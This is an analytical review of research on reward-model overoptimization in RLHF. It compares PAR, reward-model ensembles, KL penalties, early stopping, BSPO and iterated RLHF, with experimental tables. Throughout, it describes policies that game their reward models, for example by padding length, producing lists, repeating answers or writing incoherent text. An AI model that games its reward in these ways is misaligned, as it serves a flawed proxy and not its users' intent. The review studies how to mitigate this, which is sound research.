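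To test the first principle, the experimenters varied the ceiling on the raw reward and the KL coefficient over two passes through the data. Lower ceilings reduced the proxy reward and improved the win rate, as did raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1. They treat both results as support for a bounded reward, but the KL coefficient does not bound the reward. Less optimization helped in both cases, which fits any explanation of overoptimization.

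To test the second principle, the experimenters compared several S-shaped functions with and without centering, and the centered versions consistently had higher win rates. They also tried a shifted sigmoid, σ(3(m − 3)), where m is the margin over the reference. Its slope is only 0.0004 at a margin of 0 and 0.75 at a margin of 3, where PAR's slope is 0.05. With this function, the policy improved slowly at first and later began exploiting the reward model. The function has the same upper bound as PAR, so a bound alone was not enough to prevent exploitation. Rewarding the policy mainly for moving from good scores to very good ones seems to have been harmful, which fits the diagnosis.

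Fu and colleagues also compared the reward model's estimated probability of beating the reference with the judge's actual win rates. The two agreed at first, but the relationship weakened once the estimate passed about 0.8, which corresponds to a margin of 1.4. PAR still rewards higher estimates, and 0.2 of the 0.5 that a policy can gain from its starting point lies above that level. A lower ceiling might therefore work better, but the paper leaves open how quickly the reward should level off.

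### Whether PAR works by stabilizing the critic

Fu and colleagues also explain PAR's benefits by its effect on the critic. PPO trains its critic to predict the sum of future rewards by minimizing squared error. Very large rewards make that sum vary widely, so the critic learns it poorly. Its errors then enter the advantages and cause overly large policy updates. In their PPO runs, the critic's loss was smaller and steadier under PAR.

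The supporting theorem is weak. It bounds the variance of the discounted sum of rewards by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, and at the paper's γ = 0.999 that bound is one million. A simpler argument gives a more useful bound. PAR gives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of the response, so the variance is at most 0.25. But dividing the raw reward by 100 would also shrink its variance, and some of the drop in the critic's loss is due to smaller targets. The loss curves alone therefore don't show that the critic's predictions became more useful.

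Comparing algorithms is a better test, because some have no critic. Fu and colleagues trained four base models on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues with the raw reward and with PAR. They used PPO, GRPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic). GRPO has no critic, while A2C has one but lacks PPO's clipping. The percentages are win rates against the starting model's answers, as judged by GPT-5-nano.

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
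|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Raw reward declines after about 10,000 steps; PAR keeps improving | Raw reward falls to 40%; PAR stays near 74% | Both stable |
| Gemma 2 9B | Raw reward falls to 0%; PAR stable | Raw reward falls from about 50% to 0%; PAR improves modestly | Both decline slightly late in training |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw reward collapses; PAR stays above 60% | Both stable | Raw reward falls from 68% to 52%; PAR ends near 62% |
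| Qwen3 4B Base | Both improve gradually | Both stable, with little improvement | Raw reward reaches 84%; PAR reaches 81% |

The differences are largest with PPO and A2C, which supports the critic explanation. In several of those runs, however, the proxy reward eventually collapsed along with the win rate, which is better described as a training failure than as overoptimization. The raw-reward runs typically overoptimized first and then collapsed, and where PAR's advantage is largest, much of it comes from avoiding the collapse.

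The Llama run with GRPO is the clearest case of overoptimization without a critic. The raw proxy reward kept rising while the win rate fell by 16 percentage points. PAR made this drop smaller but did not prevent it. Critic stability therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though it may be most of it. With 256 test prompts, the standard error of a win rate is 2 to 3 points, so the difference between 84% and 81% for Qwen could be due to chance.

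Fu and colleagues also ran DPO on the same data. DPO has no explicit reward, so a reward transform does not apply to it. It finished slightly below PAR with GRPO on Gemma 2 2B, but had the best final win rate on Gemma 2 9B and reached about 74% on Llama.

### Why bounding does less under GRPO

GRPO's normalization may also undo part of the bounding, because the version Fu and colleagues used divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. The table shows four responses to one prompt, all scoring well above the reference.

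| Margin | PAR reward | Advantage from the raw reward | Advantage from PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | −1.07 | −1.63 |
| 5 | 0.993 | −0.53 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.9999 | 1.60 | 0.98 |

PAR compresses the rewards into a range of 0.018, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation stretches them again. The response with the suspiciously high score still gets an advantage of 0.98, down from 1.60. Fu's version of PPO normalizes advantages across a batch containing many prompts, so a prompt whose rewards have all saturated has little influence on the update. GRPO normalizes each prompt separately, so such a prompt still counts as much as any other.

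*Pref-GRPO* (2025) reports a related problem in image generation. When the scores in a group are close together, normalization turns tiny gaps into large advantages, and the policy learns to exploit spurious features. Of two reward models, the one with the smaller spread within groups led to reward hacking sooner. Skipping the division by the standard deviation might preserve more of PAR's effect, but Fu and colleagues did not report testing this. The limitation matters because GRPO and its variants have become standard in post-training, including training with preference reward models, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026).

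Zhou and colleagues tested PAR independently, as a baseline for a method that looks for high-scoring responses whose effect on the policy conflicts with that of most other responses. In Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, they report that their method did better than PAR in both dialogue and mathematics. The mathematics result is a weak test of bounding because the reward was either 0 or 1, and a transform of two values can only shift them or change the gap between them. The dialogue result is more relevant because two responses with the same score can push the policy in different directions, and no function of the score alone can distinguish them.

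### A longer plateau at about the same height

In the latest version of their paper, Fu and colleagues present a wider window for early stopping as PAR's main advantage, which means that a developer who stops training somewhat late loses less. They no longer argue for PAR on the basis of a higher peak, and acknowledge that its effect on the win rate of the best checkpoint is limited. PAR kept the win rate high for longer, including through a second pass over the data, while the two next-best methods in their comparison declined during that pass.

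They also suggest stopping when the training reward levels off, which requires no gold scores or outside benchmarks. In their experiments, the win rate was high at about that point. But the PAR reward cannot exceed 1, so it must level off eventually, even if the policy has found poor responses that the reward model greatly overrates. Stopping there works only if quality is still high, and a developer using a new reward model would need some independent judgments to check that.

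## Whether reward models make the same mistakes

Penalizing disagreement between reward models doesn't help when they all overrate the same bad response, so how much it can help depends on how often separately trained models make the same mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) studied this by comparing reward models that start from different pretrained language models with ones that differ only in their fine-tuning on preference data, as in Coste's ensembles.

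### Five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained T5, a Google language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models from different pretraining runs, and a fine-tune ensemble combines five from the same pretraining run.

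Two of the three tasks, TL;DR summarization and Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, used human preferences. In the third, XSum/NLI, the reward measured whether a news summary was consistent with its article. The policy was T5-large for summaries and a small PaLM 2 model for dialogues. Best-of-n chose from up to 64 summaries or 32 dialogue answers (a KL divergence of 3.2 and 2.5 nats), and PPO ran at several KL coefficients for 20,000 steps each, roughly to convergence.

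The main evaluator was a larger reward model, T5-XXL, fine-tuned on the same data as the others. It matched 79.5% of held-out TL;DR preferences, compared with 71.4% for the XL models, but it led by only about 2 points on the dialogues. Because it might share the smaller models' errors, the experimenters also prompted PaLM 2 Large, which had not seen the preference data, to compare each response with one from the initial policy.

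### Giving the members a common zero

The free constant in each member's rewards makes WCO unreliable without a shared zero point, and it affects the median too. If the constants differ widely, the median always comes from the member with the middle constant, so the ensemble ranks responses as that member alone would.

Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the constants by subtracting a small term from the log-likelihood that training maximizes:

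η·(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², with η = 0.01,

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. (The paper prints a plus sign, which would push the rewards away from zero.) If a model gives the two responses 5 and 3, the term is 0.64. Lowering both by 4 gives 1 and −1, which predicts the same preference and makes the term zero. The term depends only on the midpoint of the two rewards, so it doesn't shrink the gap between them. The XSum/NLI models didn't need it because they learned from labels on single examples.

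### Equal accuracy, different winners

On held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points, but they still chose different responses. Given 64 TL;DR summaries, two XL models from the same pretraining run picked the same summary as best 43% of the time, and two from different runs did so 26% of the time. The base models agreed more often, 59% and 30% of the time, so agreement did not increase with model size.

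On average, an XL reward model scored its own best-of-64 summary 2.21 points above an ordinary summary. The gain was 1.96 points when other models from the same pretraining run scored the same summaries, and 1.68 when models from other pretraining runs did. About 11% of the original gain was therefore specific to the fine-tuning seed and another 13% to the pretraining seed. The remaining 76% could be real improvement or an error common to all five pretraining runs.

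PPO training made the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses less and less correlated, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models came from different pretraining runs.

### How far the ensembles raised the frontier

In best-of-64 on TL;DR with XL models, T5-XXL rated the selected summary above the initial policy's 85.3% of the time for a single reward model, 87.3% for a fine-tune ensemble and 90.0% for a pretrain ensemble. Both ensembles averaged their members' rewards. The corresponding figures for dialogue, with 32 samples, were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. Since n is the same within each task, these are gains on the frontier, at least by this evaluator's standard.

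Taking the minimum, as WCO does, usually did worse than the other rules. With fine-tune ensembles of XL models on the dialogues, it gave an average reward of 0.814, compared with 0.811 for a single model and 0.884 for the mean. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean also tended to do slightly worse than the mean. The cautious rules did better in best-of-n only with the smallest models on TL;DR, which suggests that errors made by only one ensemble member were a bigger problem there.

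For PPO, the table gives the highest T5-XXL reward at any KL coefficient tested, with that coefficient in parentheses. The ensembles use the mean.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, base | 1.43 (0.1) | 1.50 (0.05) | 1.75 (0.05) |
| Dialogue, large | 1.83 (0.05) | 2.20 (0.025) | 2.29 (0.025) |
| Dialogue, XL | 2.32 (0.025) | 2.56 (0.01) | 2.65 (0.01) |
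| TL;DR, base | −0.40 (0.1) | −0.39 (0.1) | −0.34 (0.03) |
| TL;DR, large | 1.51 (0.03) | 1.66 (0.03) | 2.04 (0.01) |
| TL;DR, XL | 1.73 (0.01) | 2.36 (0.01) | 2.37 (0.01) |

Pretrain ensembles reached the highest peak reward in every row, though on TL;DR with XL models the fine-tune ensemble did about as well. The ensembles usually tolerated a weaker KL penalty. Many of their rewards were still rising at the weakest penalty tested, so their true peaks may be higher.

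The methods differ only when the policy moves far enough from its starting point. With XL models and a KL coefficient of 0.3, all three reached a reward of about 0.76 on the dialogues. With base models and a coefficient of 0.025, a single model ended at −0.35, the fine-tune ensemble at 0.04 and the pretrain ensemble at 1.22. The pretrain ensemble still overoptimized, since its reward was higher, at 1.75, with a coefficient of 0.05. The pretrain ensembles also gave the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

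Win rates from PaLM 2 confirmed the ranking for XL models, the only size evaluated this way. In best-of-n, single models did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks, while the advantage of pretrain over fine-tune ensembles was significant only on TL;DR. But in PPO, the PaLM 2 win rates fell at high KL divergences more often than the T5-XXL rewards did. T5-XXL therefore appears to share some of the errors that the policies exploited, so the peaks in the table are probably too high.

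### Errors that every member shared

To find shared errors, Eisenstein and colleagues read responses from the trained policies and looked for large changes in style. They then measured each change during training, both for policies trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble and for policies trained on its members alone. An error peculiar to one member should mostly disappear when the policy trains on the mean. Five changes survived:

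- **Dialogue:** about half of the answers became lists, under the ensemble and under three of its members. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers.
- **TL;DR:** summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. Preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than rejected ones and copied only slightly more.
- **XSum/NLI:** summaries became much shorter and contained fewer numbers.

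The last pair is easy to explain because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict the article. On this task, the ensembles did little better than single models, and pretrain ensembles did about as well as fine-tune ensembles.

T5-XXL gave the pretrain ensemble of large models its highest TL;DR reward, 2.04, at the KL coefficient where the summaries had doubled in length. Either those summaries were better, as some readers may prefer longer ones, or T5-XXL had learned the same bias toward length from the same comparisons.

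Eisenstein and colleagues suggest a form of extremal Goodhart as the explanation. Ensemble members tend to give different rewards to responses near the boundary between good and bad, but far from the training data they may all extend the same trend, such as higher rewards for longer responses, and so all give a high reward. Eisenstein and colleagues recommend uncertainty estimates that account for distance from the preference data, as AdvPO's estimate is designed to do.

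### Why Coste and colleagues were more optimistic

Coste and colleagues concluded that pessimistic ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization. Eisenstein's best-of-n results don't directly contradict this, because they stop at much smaller n. The disagreement is mainly about PPO, where Coste and colleagues also needed a KL penalty to prevent the decline.

Part of the gap probably comes from the labels. In Coste's experiment, a gold model labeled the data and then scored the results. If that model favored long answers, long answers were better by definition, so proxies that all learned this bias from it were not counted as wrong. The flipped labels were random, so they favored no particular style. Human labelers can have consistent habits, such as choosing the longer of two summaries when in a hurry, and every reward model trained on their choices may learn them.

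Training time also matters. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy to near convergence at each KL coefficient, while Coste and colleagues stopped their main PPO runs after 3,000 steps. A policy midway through training may have exploited the reward model less than another policy could at the same KL divergence.

The type of ensemble can't explain the gap, because fine-tune ensembles like Coste's gave the weaker protection in Eisenstein's experiment. The labels seem the most likely cause, but neither study varied one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

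### Does disagreement point to errors?

An earlier negative result raised the same suspicion about shared pretraining. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement among reward models could help choose which TL;DR summaries people should compare next. These reward models shared one pretrained model with 417 million parameters, and differed in the starting weights of the last layer and in their training examples. After 4,096 labels, choosing the comparisons with the most disagreement worked no better than choosing at random.

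To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human data, treated its predictions as the truth, and trained ensembles on labels sampled from it. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and rose only to 0.36 with 42. They suspected that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several smaller models instead. Eisenstein's experiment supports that suspicion, since separate pretraining produced more varied reward models. But Gleave and Irving measured the correlation on ordinary summaries, and disagreement might track error better on the extreme responses that a policy learns to produce.

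### How many independent opinions an ensemble contains

If k models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as averaging

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted a judgment as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human labels. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent ones. No number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

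The result was similar on RewardBench, a set of paired responses for testing reward models, where the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones. Models from different companies can therefore share many errors. However, the judges were general language models evaluating fixed examples, so these figures don't show how reward models behave on responses that a policy has optimized.

Afrin and Shihab found that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. They used another model's scores as a stand-in for true quality, so any noise in those scores looks like an error shared by all four. For example, suppose each model's error has variance 1 and the true correlation between errors is 0.3. Independent noise of variance 0.5 in the stand-in scores raises the measured correlation to 0.8/1.5 = 0.53, so four models equivalent to 2.1 independent ones appear equivalent to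 1.5. If the stand-in scores instead share the models' errors, as T5-XXL's may, those errors cancel and the models look more independent than they are.

Afrin and Shihab show that two standards with independent errors would solve the problem. Such a pair is hard to find for open-ended text. Two held-out models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

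They also compared ways of combining five reward models on 120 mathematics problems whose answers could be checked exactly. A small generator wrote 32 answers to each problem, and 44 problems had at least one correct answer. Selecting by the mean score picked a correct answer for 12 problems, while the minimum and an uncertainty penalty each did so for 13. A single model chosen in advance did so for 9. The sample is too small to rank the methods, but each of them picked a wrong answer for at least 31 of the 44 problems that had a correct one.

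*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* used four different models to judge answers, but accuracy still fell as the policy learned formulaic reasoning that most of them endorsed. With a single judge, the policy's tricks included insisting that its answer was the only logical conclusion and repeating it many times. Showing that judge the correct answer on 1% of training prompts largely prevented the collapse in accuracy, which adding three more judges had not done. This remedy only works on problems with known answers.

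### What diversity costs

A pretrain ensemble requires several pretraining runs, so it loses the compute advantage that Coste's ensembles had over a larger reward model. Five large T5 models have 3.85 billion parameters in total, more than one XL model. In the PPO results above, the ensemble of five large models beat a single XL model on TL;DR, 2.04 to 1.73, but did no better on the dialogues, 2.29 to 2.32. Five base models did worse than one large model on both tasks. A developer with enough compute for either might do just as well with the larger model.

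Using existing models from different developers avoids the extra pretraining. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on such models inherit different biases. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on identical preference data, then used them to score every possible one-word answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama reward models favored words about achievement and freedom, while the Gemma ones favored love and relationships. An ensemble of both might cancel part of each bias.

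But the gap narrowed as the preference data grew and had mostly closed at around 100,000 comparisons, although a Qwen model still differed from both. More data makes each ensemble member better but can also make them more alike. Mixed ensembles can also include weak members. On one of Kohli's datasets, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time, while the majority vote of all nine was right only 77.7% of the time.

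In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) try to get diversity without running several models. They copy parts of one network into eight "experts", train these on preference data so that they specialize, and merge them back into one reward model. In PPO with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the merged reward model generally led to higher gold rewards than four-seed ensembles using the mean, WCO or UWO. The gold reward still fell after its peak. The experts start out identical, and the experiments don't measure whether their errors differ, so the gain may not come from diversity.

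### An experiment that would separate shared errors

Eisenstein's best-of-n results could show how much of reward hacking comes from errors that reward models share if people also judged the winning responses. Suppose people preferred the best-of-64 summary to an ordinary one 75% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a gain of about 1.1 points. The reward model that selected the summary scored the gain at 2.21, and models from other pretraining runs scored it at 1.68. Of the selecting model's 1.11-point overestimate, about 0.53 would be specific to its pretraining run and 0.58 shared with the other models.

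Repeating the measurement on PPO policies from before and after the peak would show whether the shared part of the error grows with optimization. The test should include reward models from other families and some trained on other people's preferences, to distinguish errors caused by the labels from errors caused by the architecture. Using two separate groups of human judges would keep noise in their judgments from being mistaken for shared error.

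A second stage would train policies to convergence against increasingly diverse ensembles, from reward models that differ only in fine-tuning seed to reward models from different families, and compare the peak quality each policy reaches, as judged by humans. If adding new families kept raising the peak, ensembles could remove much of the remaining error. If the peak stopped rising after two or three families, better labels would probably help more than additional reward models.

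## Whether the methods beat a tuned KL penalty or early stopping

A developer worried about overoptimization can already stop training sooner or raise the KL coefficient. Neither requires extra reward models, thresholds or transforms, so a new objective is worth adopting only if it outperforms both when they are well tuned.

### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a reward model of the same size, using several KL penalty coefficients, and plotted gold reward against KL divergence. All the runs followed the same curve. A larger coefficient only made a run settle at a lower KL divergence, where an unpenalized run would have had the same gold reward.

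At a given KL divergence, policies trained with the KL penalty had higher proxy rewards than policies trained without it, but not measurably higher gold rewards. The higher proxy reward is expected in theory, because the ideal policy under a KL penalty has the highest proxy reward available at its KL divergence. In these runs, the extra proxy reward apparently came from the reward model's errors.

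PPO limits the size of each update, which also slows the policy's drift from the reference policy. This indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, and the experimenters say they do not know why.

They also warn of some evidence that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They mostly used default PPO settings and tested only one policy size and one reward-model size. The result is therefore a reason to demand a comparison with early stopping, but it doesn't prove that no penalty can raise the frontier.

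If the result holds more widely, early stopping is also easier to tune than a KL penalty. A single unpenalized run passes through every KL divergence on the curve, so a developer can save checkpoints and keep the best one. Testing each new KL coefficient requires a separate run.

### The case for stopping early

The gold-reward curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a developer doesn't have to stop at exactly the right moment. Let x be the distance d (the square root of the KL divergence) divided by its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning fit then becomes

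gain = (height of the peak)·x·(1 − log x).

In Gao's runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A developer who stops 30% too early (x = 0.7) keeps 95% of the peak gain, and one who stops 40% too late keeps 93%. A new objective that only holds the policy near the same peak can therefore recover a few percent of the peak gain for a developer who knows roughly where the peak is.

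In theory, some of the proposed objectives do little more than tune the KL penalty. Setting a threshold on a single reward, or dividing the reward by a constant, gives the same ideal policy as some choice of KL coefficient.

A skeptic would put the effort into a better reward model instead of using these methods. In Gao's experiments, the gold reward peaked later and higher with larger proxy reward models. They also gave weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. If so, a developer could predict much of the benefit of a better reward model from its validation loss, before running any reinforcement learning. Validation loss is not a reliable predictor for individual models, though, because the one member of Coste's clean-label ensemble that did not overoptimize had the highest validation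 loss.

The best evidence that these methods beat a tuned KL penalty or early stopping comes from ensembles. In Coste's PPO runs, a single reward model needed a KL coefficient of 0.2 to keep gold reward from declining, while ensembles needed only 0.01 and finished with higher gold reward. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the KL coefficient for every method and found that ensembles from separate pretraining runs gave the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Early stopping cannot match that result if a single-model run never reaches a policy with an equally good trade-off.

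Using KL divergence to decide when to stop also assumes that a small divergence means little exploitation. Kwa and colleagues showed that this assumption fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, although they found little sign of such errors in existing reward models.

### What a fair comparison needs

Experimenters should tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. If they try ten values of the new method's coefficient but only one KL coefficient, some of the gain may come from the extra tuning.

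Researchers should compare gold reward at each run's best checkpoint as well as at equal KL divergence. A method might improve gold reward only at divergences past the peak, which would not help a developer who stops training at the peak.

Picking the best checkpoint also introduces bias. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their win rates had independent standard errors of 3 percentage points, as with 256 test prompts, the highest measured win rate would exceed the true one by about 5 points on average. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint makes the errors correlated and the bias smaller. The bias favors a method with a long plateau over one with a sharp peak, because more of its checkpoints are close to the best. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its win rate on another would remove the bias.

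Finally, every method should get the same number of gold scores, whether it uses them to choose a threshold or a checkpoint. Early stopping needs 2,560 gold scores to compare ten checkpoints on 256 prompts.

### PAR's comparison after one epoch

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other remedies and plain PPO. They trained Gemma 2 2B on UltraFeedback for one epoch and evaluated the final checkpoint of each run. DeepSeek-V3 compared each model's answers with the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, and graded each model's answers on MT-Bench.

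| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| WARM, averaged weights | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Plain PPO | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Running standardization | 0.0% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clipping to a running band | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
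| ODIN, separate length and quality scores | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Reward model with L2 regularization | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |

A win rate near zero means training destroyed the model's ability to answer. When a user asked for slides on computer chips in aerospace, the policy trained with plain PPO wrote about "captivating cosmic threads" and "adaptive aeronautical nebulae". Nobody would deploy this policy if an earlier checkpoint were available.

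The starting model wins 50% of comparisons with itself by definition, so a plain PPO run stopped before its first step would score 50%. Of the 71 percentage points between PAR and plain PPO, 50 are damage that a developer could avoid by not training at all. The other 21 are PAR's gain over the starting model, and plain PPO presumably achieved some of that gain before it declined. The researchers evaluated ten checkpoints per run on their own test set and describe PAR's effect on the best checkpoint as limited. The table mainly measures how far each method's win rate had fallen by the end of the epoch.

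The KL coefficient was 0.005 for every method. In a separate experiment, raising plain PPO's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved its win rate, but the table doesn't include plain PPO at 0.1.

The min-max scaling result suggests how plain PPO might perform with a stronger KL penalty, because dividing the reward by the range of scores affects the optimal policy in the same way as raising the KL coefficient. Min-max scaling finished within 4 percentage points of PAR. Running standardization, which is also linear, failed completely, but it divides by the standard deviation, which is usually several times smaller than the range, and so corresponds to a weaker KL penalty. A stronger penalty might therefore have given plain PPO most of PAR's advantage over this training period. However, smaller rewards may also have made the critic easier to train, so the comparison cannot establish the cause.

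The log-sigmoid's result also depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues found that it beat the raw reward at every KL divergence in their experiments, which varied the KL coefficient. Here it was run with only one coefficient and scored below the starting model on length-controlled win rate, though above it on MT-Bench. A different coefficient might have changed its rank.

PAR has an advantage over early stopping because its win rate held up through a second epoch, while those of min-max scaling and WARM declined. PAR also worked about as well with one reference response per prompt as with ten, so it can be used with little extra sampling.

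### The comparison with behavior-supported regularization

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, by Dai and colleagues, compares more kinds of objective in one setup. Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), assigns the lowest possible value to tokens that the preference data do not support. The baselines were PPO with and without a KL penalty, constrained PPO, and WCO and UWO with ensembles of four reward models.

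A gold model based on Llama 3 8B relabeled 30,000 comparisons for training the proxies, which had 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model. With all three proxies, BSPO's gold reward kept rising and finished highest, while most of the baselines overoptimized. BSPO also finished ahead with 15% label noise added to the training data. The paper presents gold rewards only as curves, so the size of the differences is uncertain.

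The ensembles did not prevent overoptimization here. Answers grew almost to the maximum length the policy could generate under UWO, as they did under plain PPO. That would happen if all four reward models scored long answers too highly, because their scores would then differ little and UWO would apply little penalty. Answers were shorter under WCO, which Dai and colleagues attribute to its being more conservative.

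#### Constrained PPO with one reward model

The experimenters adapted constrained PPO to use one language model trained on preferences as the reward, instead of the original's two simple text rewards. To find the proxy point, they ran PPO several times without a KL penalty, compared the proxy rewards with gold scores and chose the most cautious turning point. They then trained with ξ-PPO, but clipped the multiplier between −1 and 1 instead of using tanh. With tanh, the multiplier had responded too slowly for their runs, which had large batches and therefore few steps.

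The proxy reward stayed near its threshold, but the gold reward kept changing. At the ideal solution, the policy meets the threshold with the smallest possible KL divergence and stops changing, so these runs had probably not reached it. The answers also varied unpredictably in length. Holding the average proxy reward constant evidently doesn't keep quality constant, since many different policies have the same average.

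This comparison uses only one reward, so it is a poor test of constrained PPO, which is meant for several rewards that peak at different times. Constrained PPO also had an advantage over the plain PPO baseline because it used gold scores to set its threshold, while plain PPO ran to the end of training. Constrained PPO still did worse than BSPO.

#### Against different KL penalties

Dai and colleagues also compared BSPO with KL penalties at several coefficients, plotting gold reward against KL divergence. With the KL penalty alone, gold reward rose reliably only near the starting policy, but with BSPO it kept rising at larger divergences. This is the most direct evidence that a coverage-based objective can move the peak in gold reward to a larger divergence, since stopping KL-penalized training earlier would not produce the policies that BSPO reached.

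The proposed explanation is that distance from the starting policy is a poor measure of where the reward model is reliable. In each of three PPO runs with different seeds, the proxy was less accurate on responses with unsupported tokens than on other responses, by 18, 9 and 16 percentage points.

BSPO needs a second output head on the reward model, which adds little computation, and a probability cutoff below which a token counts as unsupported. Cutoffs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ worked well, while 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³ slowed improvement. The published algorithm also keeps a KL penalty, but the listed settings omit its coefficient, so readers cannot tell how much of the restraint on the policy came from the KL penalty and how much from BSPO's treatment of unsupported tokens.

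#### Best and final checkpoints with another judge

Another experiment used GPT-4o as the judge instead of the gold model. The experimenters trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on the original UltraFeedback preferences and compared checkpoints from steps 79 and 158. They converted the win rates to Elo scores, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of 64%. The starting model scored 1,178.

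| Method | Step 79 | Step 158 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1,182 | 1,164 |
| WCO | 1,202 | 1,195 |
| BSPO | 1,225 | 1,254 |

At step 158, WCO led PPO by 31 points. If each method keeps its better checkpoint, the lead shrinks to 20, so about a third of WCO's final advantage came from PPO's decline. BSPO's lead over PPO shrinks proportionally less, from 90 to 72, and in a direct comparison BSPO's later checkpoint beat PPO's earlier one 60% of the time. Most of BSPO's gain therefore seems to come from raising the reward it can reach.

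Two checkpoints could easily miss a peak, since PPO might have done better before step 79 or between the two, and BSPO was still improving at the end. The experiment also has no run with a tuned KL penalty, so it is better evidence about early stopping than about the penalty.

The paper also tested DPO and its pessimistic variant RPO, which adds a supervised loss on preferred answers. DPO beat the starting model 66% of the time and RPO 71%. They won 62% and 67% of the time against PPO, but only 26% and 30% against BSPO. RPO's consistent lead over DPO suggests that the extra loss helped. Their advantage over PPO is weaker evidence, because that PPO run had severely overoptimized. The win rates also don't isolate the effect of pessimism, because BSPO could try new responses while DPO and RPO could not, which is a larger difference.

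### Renewing the reward model

Early stopping leaves the reward model's errors in place, but retraining the model on new comparisons of the policy's own responses can correct some of them. In iterated RLHF, developers collect these comparisons, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again, usually several times.

Gao and colleagues predicted the gain from their fitted curve. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, and the coefficients a and b stay the same. Each round then adds (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), so the total is

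R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k).

The gain over a single round is b·d·log k. Setting the slope to zero shows that the new peak is k times as high and occurs at k times the distance d. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, reward peaks at 1.79 with one round, at a KL divergence of 20 nats, and would peak at 7.17 with four rounds, at 321 nats. Unlimited rounds would give unlimited reward, which is implausible, and Gao and colleagues expect the law to break down when the rounds become too short. The a term does not depend on k, so in their interpretation new rounds would not reduce the loss from ordinary noise.

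*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, tested the procedure over four rounds. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxies had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the labels. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 instructions and ran PPO for 6,000 steps at a KL coefficient of 0.0001. Most configurations used eight random seeds.

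Gold reward rose over successive rounds and overoptimization became milder. But for most configurations, the gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. The assumption of constant coefficients in Gao's formula therefore looks too optimistic.

Training each reward model on all comparisons collected so far worked far better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. But the cumulative dataset grew from 1,000 comparisons in the first round to 4,000 by the fourth, so some of the improvement may come from having more data rather than newer data. Gao's proxy reward models barely beat chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and although the setups differ, 1,000 is probably very few here too. Collecting all 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy would be a useful control.

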